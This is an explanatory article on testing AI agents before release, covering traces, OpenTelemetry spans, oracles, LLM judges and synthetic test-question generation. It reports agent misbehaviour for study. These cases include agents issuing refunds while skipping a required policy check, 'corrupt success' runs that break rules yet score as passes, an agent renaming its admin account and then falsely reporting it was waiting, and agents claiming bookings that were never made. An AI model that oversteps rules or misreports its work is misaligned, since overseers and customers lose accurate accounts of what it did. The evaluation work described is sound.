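# Testing AI agents before release: traces, synthetic test sets and LLM judges

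## What it means to test an AI agent before release

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works on a task by calling tools, one step after another, until it stops. The tools are functions that developers connect to the model, such as a database query, a payment request or a program that sends email. Companies use agents in customer support, programming and office work, where a mistake can move money or change records. Testing an agent before release means giving it prepared tasks in a copy of its working environment, examining what it did, and deciding whether that version is fit for users. Developers usually call these tests "evals", short for evaluations.

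An agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal", according to the software developer Simon Willison (2025) in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*. The goal gives the loop a stopping condition. The word "agent" had been vague for years, and Willison had crowdsourced 211 definitions of it on Twitter before settling on this one.

### The agent loop

Anthropic's *How tool use works*, part of the technical documentation for that company's Claude models, describes the loop. For tools that run in the developer's own software it goes like this:

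1. The application sends the model the user's message and a list of tools, with the form of the arguments each one accepts.
2. The model replies with text for the user or with a tool call, which is a structured request to run a named function with given arguments.
3. If the reply contains a tool call, the application runs the function.
4. The application sends the model the whole conversation again, with the function's result added at the end.
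5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until a reply contains no tool call or some other stopping condition ends the run.

Application code, not the model, executes every tool call, so testers can use that code to record the calls and to point the tools at a test database instead of the real one. The ordered sequence of messages, tool calls and results in one run is the agent's trajectory, and the stored record of the run is a trace.

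### A refund that came out right

An invented shop will serve as the example throughout. Its support agent has four tools: `get_order` looks up an order, `check_policy` returns whether the shop's rules allow a refund on it, `issue_refund` pays the money back, and `send_email` writes to the customer. The shop refunds goods within 30 days of delivery, and the agent's instructions require a policy check before every refund. A customer writes that a lamp arrived nine days ago and asks for the money back. The developers expect these calls:

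`get_order` → `check_policy` → `issue_refund`

The agent makes these instead:

`get_order` → `issue_refund` → `send_email`

The agent then writes that the refund is on its way. Nine days is within the limit, so the refund happens to be allowed, the order database ends up correct, and the customer has no complaint. But the agent paid without checking, and for a lamp delivered 60 days ago the same three calls would have refunded money the shop did not owe.

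### How agents differ from ordinary software

An AI agent can give different results on the same task, so a single test run is less dependable than it is for ordinary software, which normally gives the same output for the same input. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured this variation on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems where automated tests decide whether the agent's repair works. The paper tested three models with two agent programs and two settings, running each combination on the whole set ten times, for 60,000 runs in all. The share of problems solved differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between a combination's best and worst attempts. Lowering the temperature (the setting that controls randomness in the model's choice of words) to zero did not remove the variation, because rounding and parallel processing on the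 hardware still introduce small differences. Two runs on the same problem often diverged within the first few percent of their text and went on to different solutions. One combination solved 34.4% of problems on an average single attempt, but only 15.5% five times out of five.

The spread can be far larger on a single long task. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, one agent's scores on a task that spanned several applications ranged from 0.000 to 0.679, although every run began from an identical state. So if the agent calls `check_policy` in one run of the refund case, that is only weak evidence that it will do so in the next.

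Errors also carry forward. The model receives the whole conversation at every step, so a failed call and its error message remain in its input for all later decisions, as *The Cost of Failure* (2026) points out. *Evaluating AI Agents in Production* (2026) repeats the common calculation that an agent with a 95% chance of getting each step right completes a 20-step task only 36% of the time (0.95 to the 20th power). That assumes the steps are independent and that the agent never repairs a mistake, but agents often do. *When to Intervene?* (2026) examined 727 runs that contained errors. Agents completed the task in 60.0% of the runs where they recovered from every error, in 20.6% where they recovered from none, and in 18.0% where they recovered from only some. Recovery probably does not explain the whole gap, since a harder task can make both recovery and success less likely.

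An agent's mistake may not become visible until long after it happens. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an annotation of 1,794 programming-agent runs in which the first error typically came early and its symptoms much later. It also describes an agent that was logged into a chat system as administrator and renamed its own account "Alex Turner". Over the remaining 81 turns, it reported that it was still waiting for a reply. The run ended with the task unfinished and the account still misnamed.

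An agent can also take many valid paths to a result. Anthropic's engineers advise grading what the agent produced instead of requiring a fixed sequence of tool calls, because agents regularly find good approaches that the test's designers had not thought of. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes how the company's model Opus 4.5 "failed" a flight-booking test by finding a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better. Applied strictly, the advice would pass the refund run. However, Anthropic's own sketch of a refund test includes an identity check among the required calls. Husain and Shankar (2026), in *AI Evals*, a guide drawn from their courses for engineers and product managers, likewise treat a well-formed tool call as wrong if the system skipped a required check before it. The sensible reading is that a test should require a particular step only where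 a rule makes it compulsory.

The agent's final message is poor evidence of what happened. An agent can write that it has booked a flight when the database holds no reservation. Even when the database is correct, the agent may have broken rules to get there, which Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) call "corrupt success" in *Beyond Task Completion*. They ran three models from 2025 on τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated airline and retail customer service, and used GPT-5 to look for violations. Depending on the model and the domain, 27% to 78% of the runs that the benchmark had counted as successes contained at least one violation. The researchers read all 131 such airline cases themselves and confirmed about 94% or more. Their standard is strict, since one misquoted rule or invented price in a message disqualifies a run. Actions that broke policy, as in the refund example, made up 24% to 35% of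 the airline violations.

An agent can omit a step without committing a violation. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) describes an airline run that earned full marks even though the agent cancelled a reservation without looking it up afterwards to confirm the change. The lookup came from a predicted plan for the task. Whether omitting it is a fault depends on what the airline requires.

### The instruments

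An evaluation set is a fixed collection of test cases that developers use to compare versions of an agent. The set is synthetic if a model wrote all or most of the cases. Each case contains at least a request and a starting state. It may also contain a reference, which is the known correct answer, tool sequence or final state. Developers then score each version with two kinds of automatic test. A rule-based check is code that examines the trace or the final state without calling a model. An LLM judge is a large language model prompted to score another model's output or trajectory.

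On the refund run, these tests would disagree:

| Test | What it examines | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based check of the final state | Order database | Pass |
| Rule-based check that `check_policy` comes before `issue_refund` | Tool calls in the trace | Fail |
| Rule-based check for the exact expected sequence | Tool calls in the trace | Fail, and it would fail a run whose only departure was a harmless extra email |
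| LLM judge that sees only the conversation | Messages | Probably pass |
| LLM judge that sees the trace and the shop's rules | Whole trajectory | Fail, if the judge notices the missing call |

### The oracle problem

Software testers had met this difficulty long before language models. A test oracle is a procedure that separates correct from incorrect behaviour of the system under test, and the oracle problem is the difficulty of obtaining one. The term "test oracle" dates from a 1978 work by William Howden, according to the standard survey by Barr, Harman and colleagues, in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (2015). They define two properties by comparison with the ground truth *G*, an imaginary oracle that is always right. For an oracle *D* and an observed behaviour *a*:

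- *D* is sound if *D*(*a*) ⇒ *G*(*a*): whatever the oracle accepts is in fact correct.
- *D* is complete if *G*(*a*) ⇒ *D*(*a*): the oracle accepts everything that is correct.

In general, no oracle is both sound and complete. The shop's database check is unsound because it accepts a run that broke a rule, and the exact-sequence check is incomplete because it rejects good runs that took different steps. Most choices in agent testing reduce one of these errors but increase the other. When no automatic oracle is good enough, a person has to judge the behaviour, which is slow and expensive.

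Agents make testing harder. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) notes that the same question can have several acceptable answers, and that what counts as acceptable may depend on who is asking. A check has to allow that variation and still catch real failures.

Benchmarks, the shared test sets researchers use to compare models, avoid the problem by supplying a reference for every case. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) formally describes each task in a tool-calling benchmark as a request, a starting state, a set of tools and an expected outcome. The benchmark is valid to the extent that its automatic verdict on a run matches that of an expert who reads the trace.

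A test's recorded result can differ widely from the agent's actual performance, because the oracle that judges each run is itself software. Chen (2026), in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, audited τ-bench, whose scoring function works out the correct final database by replaying the reference calls in the environment where the agent has just worked. The function does not undo the replay, so the database then holds the reference solution. The first score is unaffected, because the function takes a fingerprint of the agent's database before the replay. However, Chen's test program scored each run again after the session had closed, and recorded 4,194 correct databases in 4,320 runs. When Chen replayed the agents' recorded calls on a clean database, the number fell to 2,883 and the overall success rate fell from 94.3% to 65.5%. The correction affected some agents more than others and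 changed which one ranked first.

A deployed service usually has no reference answers. Nobody has marked in advance, for example, whether the next customer qualifies for a refund. *AlphaEval* (2026), a benchmark built from companies' actual requirements, adds that production tasks have unwritten constraints that outsiders cannot see. Testers can still use a partial oracle, which settles some questions and leaves others open. For example, code can check that `check_policy` came before `issue_refund` in any refund without knowing whether the customer qualifies.

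### Offline and online evaluation

Offline evaluation runs the agent on an evaluation set before release. Developers can repeat it after every change, and they can supply references to score against. But the cases may not resemble what users ask, in which case a good score gives false confidence. Online evaluation scores a sample of live traffic after the agent has responded. It catches problems that nobody thought to test for, but only after they have reached users, and mostly without references.

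Husain and Shankar recommend small, carefully chosen offline test sets, often of 100 cases or somewhat more, with code checks wherever possible because the tests run often. For live traffic, they expect more use of LLM judges, which can work without a reference answer. A guardrail is separate from both kinds of evaluation. It is a fast check inside the running service that can block an action before it takes effect. In the shop, a guardrail would have stopped the refund call. An offline test could have shown the developers the fault before release, and online evaluation could have found it after the shop had paid the refund.

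### The order of work

Testing an agent begins with recording its runs, because neither a person nor a program can examine a tool call that wasn't recorded. The next step is to collect test cases, and Anthropic suggests starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures. A new product has few real failures to draw on, so teams often have a model write cases from the product's documentation. *Evaluating AI Agents in Production* advises that a person approve the expected outcome of each case before anyone relies on it.

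The developers next score the results, first with rule-based checks and then with judges for the questions that code cannot settle. In Anthropic's experience, when a strong model fails every one of many attempts at a task, the task is most often broken, so a low score does not always mean a bad agent. The developers then search the traces for the earliest step that went wrong in each failure and decide whether to release the version, repair it or keep the old one.

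Developers add failures found after release to the evaluation set and run the next version of the agent on them, since rechecking the old trace would not test the new version. Anthropic also advises testing both situations where a behaviour should occur and situations where it should not. For the shop, that means at least two refund cases, one with the lamp delivered nine days ago and one with a lamp delivered 60 days ago, where the final database is correct only if the agent refuses the refund.

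## Recording an agent's run as a trace

An ordinary log of the refund run would list events in the order they happened. A trace stores the same run as a tree of spans, where each span covers one timed operation and points to the larger operation it belongs to. Engineers followed requests through web services this way long before they built agents, and many agent frameworks now do the same through OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that supplies shared code and a shared data format for recording what software does.

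### How instrumentation builds a trace

Instrumentation is the code that does the recording. Some agent frameworks include it. Otherwise a team adds a library that wraps the framework, or writes its own. In the shop's agent it would work like this:

1. When the customer's message arrives, the instrumentation opens a root span for the whole run. The span gets a start time, its own identifier and a trace identifier that all later spans of the run will share.
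2. When the application calls the model, the instrumentation opens another span and stores the root span's identifier in it as the parent. It does the same whenever the application runs a tool.
3. It attaches attributes to each span. These are named values, such as the model's name or the number of tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes).
4. When the operation ends, the instrumentation records the end time and, if the operation failed, the type of error.
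5. An exporter sends the finished spans to a storage service, which rebuilds the tree from the parent identifiers.

Busy services often keep only a sample of their traces, and the software may choose which ones when a span opens. OpenTelemetry recommends setting a few attributes, such as the operation and the model, at that moment so the software can use them to choose. Because nobody knows yet whether the run will fail, this sampling can discard failed runs, so a team testing before release should keep every trace.

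Where a span starts and stops also matters. Holloran (2026), in *Tracing LLM Calls with OpenTelemetry*, warns against leaving automatic retries outside the span for a model call. If the provider rejects the first attempt and accepts the second, the trace shows one fast call, although the user waited for both attempts.

### The spans for an agent, a model and a tool

OpenTelemetry's semantic conventions are agreed names for spans and attributes, so one program can read traces written by another. OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* shows a trace from the coding assistant VS Code Copilot, with an `invoke_agent` span at the top and `chat` and `execute_tool` spans below it. *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines the `invoke_agent` span, and *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines the model and tool spans. The table omits the `gen_ai.` prefix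 from every name except `error.type`, which doesn't have it.

| Span | What it covers | Main attributes | Attributes that developers must switch on |
|---|---|---|---|
| `invoke_agent` | The agent's whole run | `agent.name`, `agent.version`, `conversation.id`, token counts, `error.type` | Messages |
| `chat` | One model call | `request.model`, `response.model`, `usage.input_tokens`, `usage.output_tokens`, `response.finish_reasons`, `error.type` | `system_instructions`, `input.messages`, `output.messages`, `tool.definitions` |
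| `execute_tool` | One run of a tool | `tool.name`, `tool.call.id`, `error.type` | `tool.call.arguments`, `tool.call.result` |

The attribute `error.type` appears only if the operation ended in an error, and holds a short error class such as `timeout` or `500`. If `issue_refund` runs normally and returns the text "refund refused", its span has no error type, so a check that looks only for errors would miss the refusal. The result attribute is meant for successful executions, so a failed tool's full error message may appear only in the input of the next model call.

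Token counts are also easy to get wrong. The `invoke_agent` span can have its own counts, so a program that adds up every span in the tree may count the same tokens twice. Providers also differ in how they count cached tokens, which come from the beginning of a prompt that has already been processed and saved for reuse. OpenTelemetry's input count should include cached tokens. According to Holloran, OpenAI's count already includes them, while Anthropic leaves them out of its `input_tokens` field and reports them separately. If the second model call in the refund run reads 3,300 tokens, 3,000 of them from the cache, instrumentation that copies Anthropic's field will record only 300.

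### The refund run as a span tree

The refund run has four model calls and three tool calls. If the operations follow one another without gaps, the trace looks like this:

```
invoke_agent support_agent        0.0–8.2 s
├─ chat                           0.0–1.5 s   3,000 in, 100 out   tool_calls
├─ execute_tool get_order         1.5–1.7 s
├─ chat                           1.7–3.2 s   3,300 in, 100 out   tool_calls
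├─ execute_tool issue_refund      3.2–3.8 s
├─ chat                           3.8–5.8 s   3,600 in, 150 out   tool_calls
├─ execute_tool send_email        5.8–6.2 s
└─ chat                           6.2–8.2 s   3,900 in, 150 out   stop
```

The last column is the finish reason, which records why the model stopped writing. In the first three calls it stopped to request a tool, and in the fourth it had finished its reply to the customer.

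The tree contains no `check_policy` span before the refund. No tool call ended in an error, and the recorded times and token counts can be used to calculate latency and cost. The input grows by 300 tokens at each model call because the application resends the whole conversation. About 100 of the first 300 added tokens are the model's previous reply, so the order record that `get_order` returned accounts for about 200.

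With the default settings, a reader cannot see which order the agent looked up, how much it refunded or what it told the customer. A run on a lamp delivered 60 days ago could produce exactly the same tree. The reader also cannot tell from the tree why the check is missing. The model may have ignored its instructions, in which case the prompt or the model needs work. Or a developer may have accidentally removed `check_policy` from the model's list of tools, in which case the configuration file needs correcting.

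Recording the messages and tool definitions would distinguish those two cases, but it would not necessarily show why the model ignored an instruction. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) points out that agent spans do not expose a model's private reasoning. OpenTelemetry has an attribute for the number of tokens the model used for reasoning, but that count does not show what the model considered.

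### A standard still in development

The conventions are new, and older traces use different attribute names. In the talk *OpenTelemetry GenAI in the wild*, Groves (2026), an engineer at the monitoring company Datadog, says that several tracing projects invented their own names in 2023 and early 2024, before OpenTelemetry had a working group for the subject. According to Groves, the first version that could describe modern agents was 1.37, which introduced a structured format for messages in mid-2025.

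The generative AI conventions changed in every release from 1.37 to 1.41, according to the database company Greptime (2026). For example, version 1.37 replaced `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`, and version 1.41 required the `execute_tool` span's name to include the tool's name.

In June 2026 OpenTelemetry moved the conventions into their own repository so that they could change independently of its other standards. Wang dates the move to version 1.42.0 of the main conventions, and found on 21 August that the new repository had no official release and that its contents were still marked "Development". OpenTelemetry's *Moved*, the notice that replaced the old page, confirms the new location but gives no date. OpenTelemetry (2026) announced no release of the conventions in its blog posts from 29 October to 16 November, and on 4 December Holloran wrote that every convention in the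 repository was still in development.

"Development" means that names can still change. OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI*, the older list of attributes, uses `gen_ai.usage.cache_creation.input_tokens` for tokens written to a cache, whereas Holloran's code from December uses `gen_ai.usage.cache_write.input_tokens`. A cost report that looks for one name will miss tokens recorded under the other. Groves warns that such mismatches put zeros in a dashboard without raising an error.

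Upgrading a library may not switch it to the new names either. OpenTelemetry asks libraries that used version 1.36 or earlier to keep producing the old format until the user sets an environment variable to switch. Two teams with the same library can therefore record different attributes. A team is safest if it pins the version it uses and treats a change of attribute names like any other change to its test code.

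*Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack* (Smith, 2026) reports that Anthropic added OpenTelemetry trace export to its developer platform as a public beta in October 2026.

### Missing, flattened and duplicated spans

A trace contains only the operations someone instrumented. Companies often send their model calls through a gateway, a shared service between their applications and the model providers. Wang, whose company sells one, notes that a gateway can record the traffic passing through it but not planning or tool calls inside the application. In the shop, a gateway alone would record the four `chat` spans but not the three tool spans.

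Libraries that all advertise OpenTelemetry support can also record the same run differently. Groves compared more than a dozen of them in May 2026:

- OpenLIT attached tool calls to the parent span as attributes instead of giving each one its own `execute_tool` span.
- Spring AI used the right names but stored every value as text, including token counts.
- OpenInference and Langfuse had adapters that replaced the standard names with their own.
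- A wrapper around a framework that already records its own spans could record each operation twice.

Some of these libraries have probably changed since, but each fault would affect a test. Suppose the shop requires every `issue_refund` span to follow a `check_policy` span. If the library has created no tool spans, no `issue_refund` span can break the rule, and the test passes. If a wrapper duplicates the spans, a test for double refunds fails even though the shop paid only once.

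A missing span is therefore ambiguous. As an OpenTelemetry blog post from November 2026 points out, an empty dashboard can mean that nothing happened or that the system stopped reporting. In the refund run, the finish reasons offer a partial check. Three model calls ended with a tool request and the trace has three tool spans. The counts match, but a span could still be missing because a model can request two tools in one reply. The recorded messages are better evidence, since the input of the last model call contains every earlier tool request and result. If `check_policy` is missing there too, the agent almost certainly did not call it, unless the application shortens its history.

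Groves advises developers to look at the raw spans instead of trusting claims of compatibility, and to try Weaver, an OpenTelemetry tool that compares recorded attributes with the official list. The shop could test its tracing with a simple scripted run that calls each of the four tools once and forces one call to fail. The trace should then have exactly four tool spans and one error.

Someone also has to keep the instrumentation working as the framework changes. OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) describes an attempt to have a group of AI agents do much of this work. The agents inspect a framework, propose a plan, write the code and check its output with Weaver. Engineers review the plan and the code.

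### Capturing and redacting content

The most useful parts of a trace for judging an agent are the parts that OpenTelemetry leaves out by default. Messages and tool results can contain names, addresses and payment details, and they can exceed the size limits of the storage service. OpenTelemetry describes three ways to handle them:

1. Record no content, which is the default.
2. Record content on the spans. OpenTelemetry considers this suitable where the volume is manageable and privacy rules either do not apply or are met by the storage, for example before release.
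3. Store content elsewhere and put a reference to it on the span. OpenTelemetry recommends this for live services with sensitive data or large volumes, because the separate store can have stricter access rules.

Developers usually have to turn on content recording. Holloran describes an environment variable that controls this and defaults to `NO_CONTENT`, and Microsoft's Agent Framework has an `EnableSensitiveData` setting. Google Cloud's *Observability for AI agent developers* describes a configuration that keeps prompts and responses containing images or other media in a storage bucket, outside the trace.

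For tests with invented customers, it makes sense to record everything on the spans. Traces of real customers need redaction, which means removing or replacing private data before storage. Redaction is difficult because the same data can appear in several spans. If the order record in the refund run includes the customer's address, full capture stores that address in the result of `get_order` and again in the input of the second, third and fourth model calls, so redacting only the tool span leaves three copies.

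A team can redact inside the application or after the data has left it. OpenTelemetry allows instrumentation to offer a hook, a developer-supplied function that receives messages before anything stores them and can change them. The instrumentation should then record any changed content on the span in place of the original. To redact after the data has left the application, a team can use the OpenTelemetry Collector, a separate program that receives spans and forwards them. Honeycomb's *OpenTelemetry Collector Configuration for LLM Observability* (2026) describes using it to remove sensitive content and to convert differing attribute names to a common form. One Collector can serve many applications, but private data leaves each application before the Collector can redact it. With either method, a team must also decide how long to keep traces and who may read them, and Wang recommends writing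 that policy before turning content capture on.

Redaction can also remove information that a test needs. If the shop replaces all dates with "[DATE]", nobody can tell from the trace whether the lamp arrived nine or 60 days ago. Replacing each private value with a consistent substitute preserves more information. If the same email address always becomes "customer_17", a check can still confirm that the agent wrote to the person who placed the order.

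### State that the trace does not contain

Even a full record of messages omits much of the situation in which the agent acted. `get_order` returns only one order, and the trace will not show that another employee had already refunded it unless a tool returned that fact. OpenTelemetry's attributes for agents have no field for a complete copy of the environment, so testers have to save the database themselves before and after the run and put an identifier for each copy on the root span.

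A trace can also omit the model's version. A developer may request a model by a general name and leave the provider to decide which version responds. In OpenTelemetry's example, the requested model is `gpt-4` and the responding model is `gpt-4-0613`. A trace that keeps only the requested name cannot show that the provider switched versions between two test runs. Changes to the agent's prompt and code can go unrecorded too, so developers should give each a version number and change it at every edit.

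Traces also often lack the list of tools. OpenTelemetry leaves it out by default because it can be long, and its later wording recommends omitting the optional parts of each definition even when the list is recorded. Models often use the tools' descriptions to choose between them, so a team studying wrong choices should record the full definitions, or store them once and refer to that version from each `chat` span.

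### What each later use needs

Test results can go into the same record. The conventions include an event called `gen_ai.evaluation.result`, with fields for a score, a label such as "pass" and an explanation. OpenTelemetry only stores the verdict, as Wang stresses, and a rule-based check, an LLM judge or a person has to produce it. What else the trace must hold depends on what the developers want to do with it:

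| Use | What the trace must hold |
|---|---|
| Rule-based checks of tool calls | One span for each executed call, with its name, arguments, result, times and any error |
| Cost and latency | Start and end times that include retries, token counts with cached tokens shown separately, and the model that answered |
| Scoring by an LLM judge | The complete messages, instructions and tool results, and the version of the shop's rules in force |
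| Locating a wrong choice of tool | The definitions of all tools offered at each model call, and everything the model had read by then |
| Finding the step that made a run fail | The full trajectory and, for any attempt to replay it, a copy of the environment that testers can restore |
| Comparing versions before release | Identifiers for the test case, the attempt, the agent version, the model version and the starting database |

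## Generating test questions from documentation

The simplest test case a model can write from a product's documentation is a question that the agent should be able to answer from the text. Tests of tasks that change data, such as issuing a refund, also need a starting database and often a simulated customer.

Most of the research concerns retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). In a RAG system, a search program called a retriever finds passages in a collection of documents, and a language model writes an answer from them. An agent with a search tool does much the same, except that it can search several times. Suppose the shop extends `check_policy` so that it also searches the refund policy, which has four passages:

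1. Customers may return goods for a refund within 30 days of delivery.
2. Customers pay the return postage unless the goods are faulty.
3. Card payments are Type A, and gift-card payments are Type B.
4. Refunds take 3 working days for Type A payments and 10 for Type B.

### One question per passage

The simplest method has four steps:

1. Split the documents into passages.
2. Give a model one passage and ask for a question that the passage answers, together with the answer.
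3. Filter out bad questions.
4. Store each question with its answer, which becomes the reference, and with the passage it came from.

A team that keeps the source passage for each question can test the retriever separately from the answer. If the agent gives a wrong answer, the team can check whether the retriever returned the right passage.

Es, James and colleagues (2023) give an early example in *Ragas*. They chose 50 Wikipedia pages about events since the start of 2022 and asked ChatGPT to write one question per page from the page's introduction, then answer it using the same introduction. They told it to make the questions moderately difficult and to avoid phrases like "provided context", which no real user would write. They needed the questions to check their scoring methods, which mostly work without a reference answer.

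*ARES* (Saad-Falcon, Potts and colleagues, 2023) adds a filter. It shows the model at least five example questions from the same field, has it write a question and answer for each passage, and keeps the question only if a retriever returns the source passage as its first result. This removes vague questions that could belong to any passage, but it also removes every other question the retriever gets wrong. If a team filters with the retriever it wants to test, that retriever will get a perfect score on the remaining questions, so the team should filter with a different one.

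ARES used its generated questions to train three small judge models, and used about 150 examples labelled by people to correct the judges' scores. In its basic form, the correction, called prediction-powered inference, subtracts a judge's average error on the labelled examples from its score on a larger set. Suppose a judge passes 80% of a large set of answers. If it passes 78% of the labelled examples and people pass only 72%, its pass rate on those examples is 6 points too high, so the corrected estimate for the large set is 74%. The method also gives a confidence interval, usually narrower than one based on the labelled examples alone.

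Random sampling of passages can miss whole topics, and internal documents can contain personal data that the model then copies into the test set. In *Diverse And Private Synthetic Datasets Generation for RAG evaluation*, Driouich, Cao and Thomas (2025) group passages by meaning, sample from every group, and replace personal data before any question is written. GPT-4.1 rated the diversity of 100 questions generated this way at 9.0 out of 10, compared with 7.6 for questions from a direct prompt. The replacement step was 75% to 90% accurate for most types of personal data, so someone still has to check the output. The researchers did not compare their questions with real ones.

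### Questions that need several passages

A question written from one passage usually asks for one fact, often in the passage's own words. Sharma, Shanker and colleagues (2026), in *CoverSynth*, describe a generator that tries to produce a wider and harder mix. They work at Scale AI, which sells evaluation data and so has a commercial interest in showing that such data is useful. Their system, published in October 2026, works like this:

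1. A model reads the passages and infers a few personas, which are descriptions of likely users with their knowledge of the subject and their style of asking. It also writes a "lens", a short statement of what to look for in each passage.
2. A model lists the concepts, references and acronyms in each passage. The program builds a graph from them, linking each concept to as many as 15 others with similar meanings and linking concepts whose passages cite each other.
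3. A clustering algorithm divides the graph into groups of related passages. Within each group, a planner looks for passages that answer a question only when combined, passages that conflict, and passages that stand alone.
4. A model drafts a question for one persona and one of eight purposes, such as looking up a fact, comparing two things or explaining a fault. It also copies out the quotes that support the answer.
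5. Several checks accept the draft, send it back for repair or reject it.

The system describes the structure of a question with two numbers. Breadth is how many pieces of evidence the answer needs. Depth is how many times a searcher must use one piece of evidence to find the next. From the shop's policy, it might produce these:

| Kind | Breadth | Depth | Question | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
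| Single lookup | 1 | 0 | How long do I have to send something back? | Passage 1 |
| Aggregation | 2 | 0 | If I just don't like the lamp, how long do I have to return it and who pays the postage? | Passages 1 and 2 |
| Chain | 2 | 1 | I paid with a gift card. When will I get my money back? | Passage 3, then passage 4 |

In the chained question, passage 4 contains the answer but doesn't mention gift cards, so the agent has to learn from passage 3 that a gift card is a Type B payment.

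The exact-quote check is ordinary code that tests whether a quote appears character for character in its source passage. It rejects evidence that the model invented or paraphrased. In the four question sets that Sharma and colleagues examined most closely, two generated and two written by people, all 929 quotes passed. But a genuine quote may still not answer the question, so models make the remaining checks.

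One model plays the persona and rejects questions that the persona would not ask at work or that refer to the document itself ("What does section 2 say?"). Another check flags questions that copy too much of the passage's wording or list the possible answers ("Is it 14 days or 30?"). An adversarial verifier then receives only the question and the quotes. It decides whether the quotes are enough for a correct answer, whether each quote contributes, and whether the question gives the answer away. For a chain, it also checks that the question does not supply the missing link. "When do Type B refunds arrive?" would fail because the agent could go straight to passage 4. The system allows two repairs before it discards a draft.

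In the published tests, GPT-5.6 Sol both drafted the questions and made these judgements. A model that misreads a policy while writing a question may misread it the same way while checking. A model from another company, or a person who reads a sample, would be a more independent check.

### Unanswerable questions

Customers also ask things that the documentation does not settle, and the simple method never produces such a question. CoverSynth makes them by changing one thing in a question that has already passed its checks. It has eight kinds of edit, which fall into four families:

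| Family | Checked question | Edited question | Correct response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported | How long do I have to send something back? | How long do I have to exchange something? | Say that the policy does not cover exchanges |
| False premise | When do the 30 days for returns start? | When do the 60 days for returns start? | Correct the number |
| Underspecified | I paid with a gift card. When will I get my money back? | When will I get my money back? | Ask how the customer paid |
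| Ambiguous reference | I bought a lamp by card and a rug by gift card. When will the refund for the rug arrive? | I bought a lamp by card and a rug by gift card. When will the refund for it arrive? | Ask which item |

Because the two versions differ in only one respect, a team that runs both can tell whether the agent noticed that change. Two models check the edited question. One confirms that it contains the intended fault, and the other tries to answer it anyway. The system keeps the question only if the second model fails. This failure is weaker evidence that a question is unanswerable for the unsupported family than for the others, since the model may have missed a passage that answers it.

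The labels also assume that the agent has only the documents. The shop's agent could respond to "When will I get my money back?" by calling `get_order` and reading how the customer paid. A test that accepts only a clarifying question would then fail this agent, even though looking up the payment method is better than asking the customer. Before using such questions on an agent with tools, a team should check whether any tool supplies the missing fact.

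In their closest study, Sharma and colleagues ran six agents, pairing each of two agent programs with Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5. On a collection of fictional company policies called RepLiQA, the agents recognised 85% to 100% of the false premises, but only 6% to 42% of the underspecified questions and 5% to 64% of the ambiguous ones. Each type had only 9 to 13 questions on this collection, so a few different verdicts would change these percentages a lot. The scores also measure only whether the agent classified the question correctly, not whether it then asked the customer something useful.

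### Measuring coverage and evidence

A large test set can still concentrate on a few topics or one kind of question. Sharma and colleagues measure the spread of questions with normalized entropy. If *n* is the number of categories and *pᵢ* is the share of questions in category *i*, then

*H* = −(Σ *pᵢ* log *pᵢ*) / log *n*

The result is 1 when every category has the same share and 0 when one category has all the questions. For four categories with shares of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10%, it is about 0.68. CoverSynth's version uses 32 categories, formed by splitting each of eight purposes by whether the question needs several documents and whether it needs a chain.

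The other main measure is the share of topic clusters (groups of passages on related subjects) that have no test questions. If the shop's documents form ten clusters and two have no test questions, the share is 20%, and the agent could fail on every question about those two clusters without affecting its score.

Sharma and colleagues compared their questions with existing sets on five document collections. Three of those sets came with their collections, and an earlier generator, MiRAGE, produced the other two.

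| Measure | CoverSynth | Existing sets |
|---|---|---|
| Normalized entropy over 32 question types | 0.77–0.91 | 0.35–0.70 |
| Topic clusters with no question | 0–18% | 31–59% |

CoverSynth aims for this kind of spread when it chooses passages and question types, so the result mostly confirms that its scheduling works. It did worse than MiRAGE on a stricter measure for one collection, a law firm's files, where 76% of the documents belonged to at least one cluster with five or more questions, compared with 99% for MiRAGE.

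Customers ask about some topics more often than others, so a perfectly even spread is also an odd target if the aim is to predict how an agent will do with them. Entropy is more useful for finding gaps in a test set than for showing that the set is realistic.

To test the evidence attached to each question, the researchers gave quotes to Claude Opus 5 and asked it to answer. They calculated:

- **Sufficiency:** the share of questions that the model answers correctly from the cited quotes alone.
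- **Uniqueness:** among those questions, the share that it gets wrong when it sees only similar passages from elsewhere in the collection.
- **Necessity:** for the same questions, the share of cited quotes whose removal makes the answer wrong.

Sufficiency ranged from 0.70 to 0.97 and uniqueness from 0.68 to 0.99 across the five collections. Necessity was only 0.49 to 0.67, so the model could often answer without a quote the generator had marked as evidence.

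Some of those extra quotes may still be useful. For example, if passage 4 said "10 for Type B (gift cards)", a reader who had it would not need passage 3, but someone searching might need passage 3 to find passage 4. The sufficiency score is also imperfect, because the model may be able to answer without the quotes. Human annotation was not clearly better on this measure. On TechQA, a collection of IBM support notes, the human questions scored 0.61 and the generated ones 0.72.

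### Whether harder questions make a better test

If every version of an agent gets nearly every question right, the test cannot help anyone choose between them. Sharma and colleagues argue that their generated questions avoid this problem. On RepLiQA, every retrieval system they tested cited every reference document in every run for 91% of the human-written questions (118 of 130), but for only 12% of the generated ones (12 of 100). On TechQA, the figures were 50% and 23%. The paper's abstract lists 12 systems, but the detailed results cover only nine, which were three ordinary search methods and the six agents, with each agent run three times.

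The generated questions also separated the three Claude models more clearly. The researchers compared each pair of models within each agent program, making 12 comparisons on each collection. On the generated questions, the model they expected to be stronger scored higher in all 12, with a 95% confidence interval for the difference entirely above zero. On the human questions, that happened in only four. Seven of the other intervals included zero, and one was entirely below zero.

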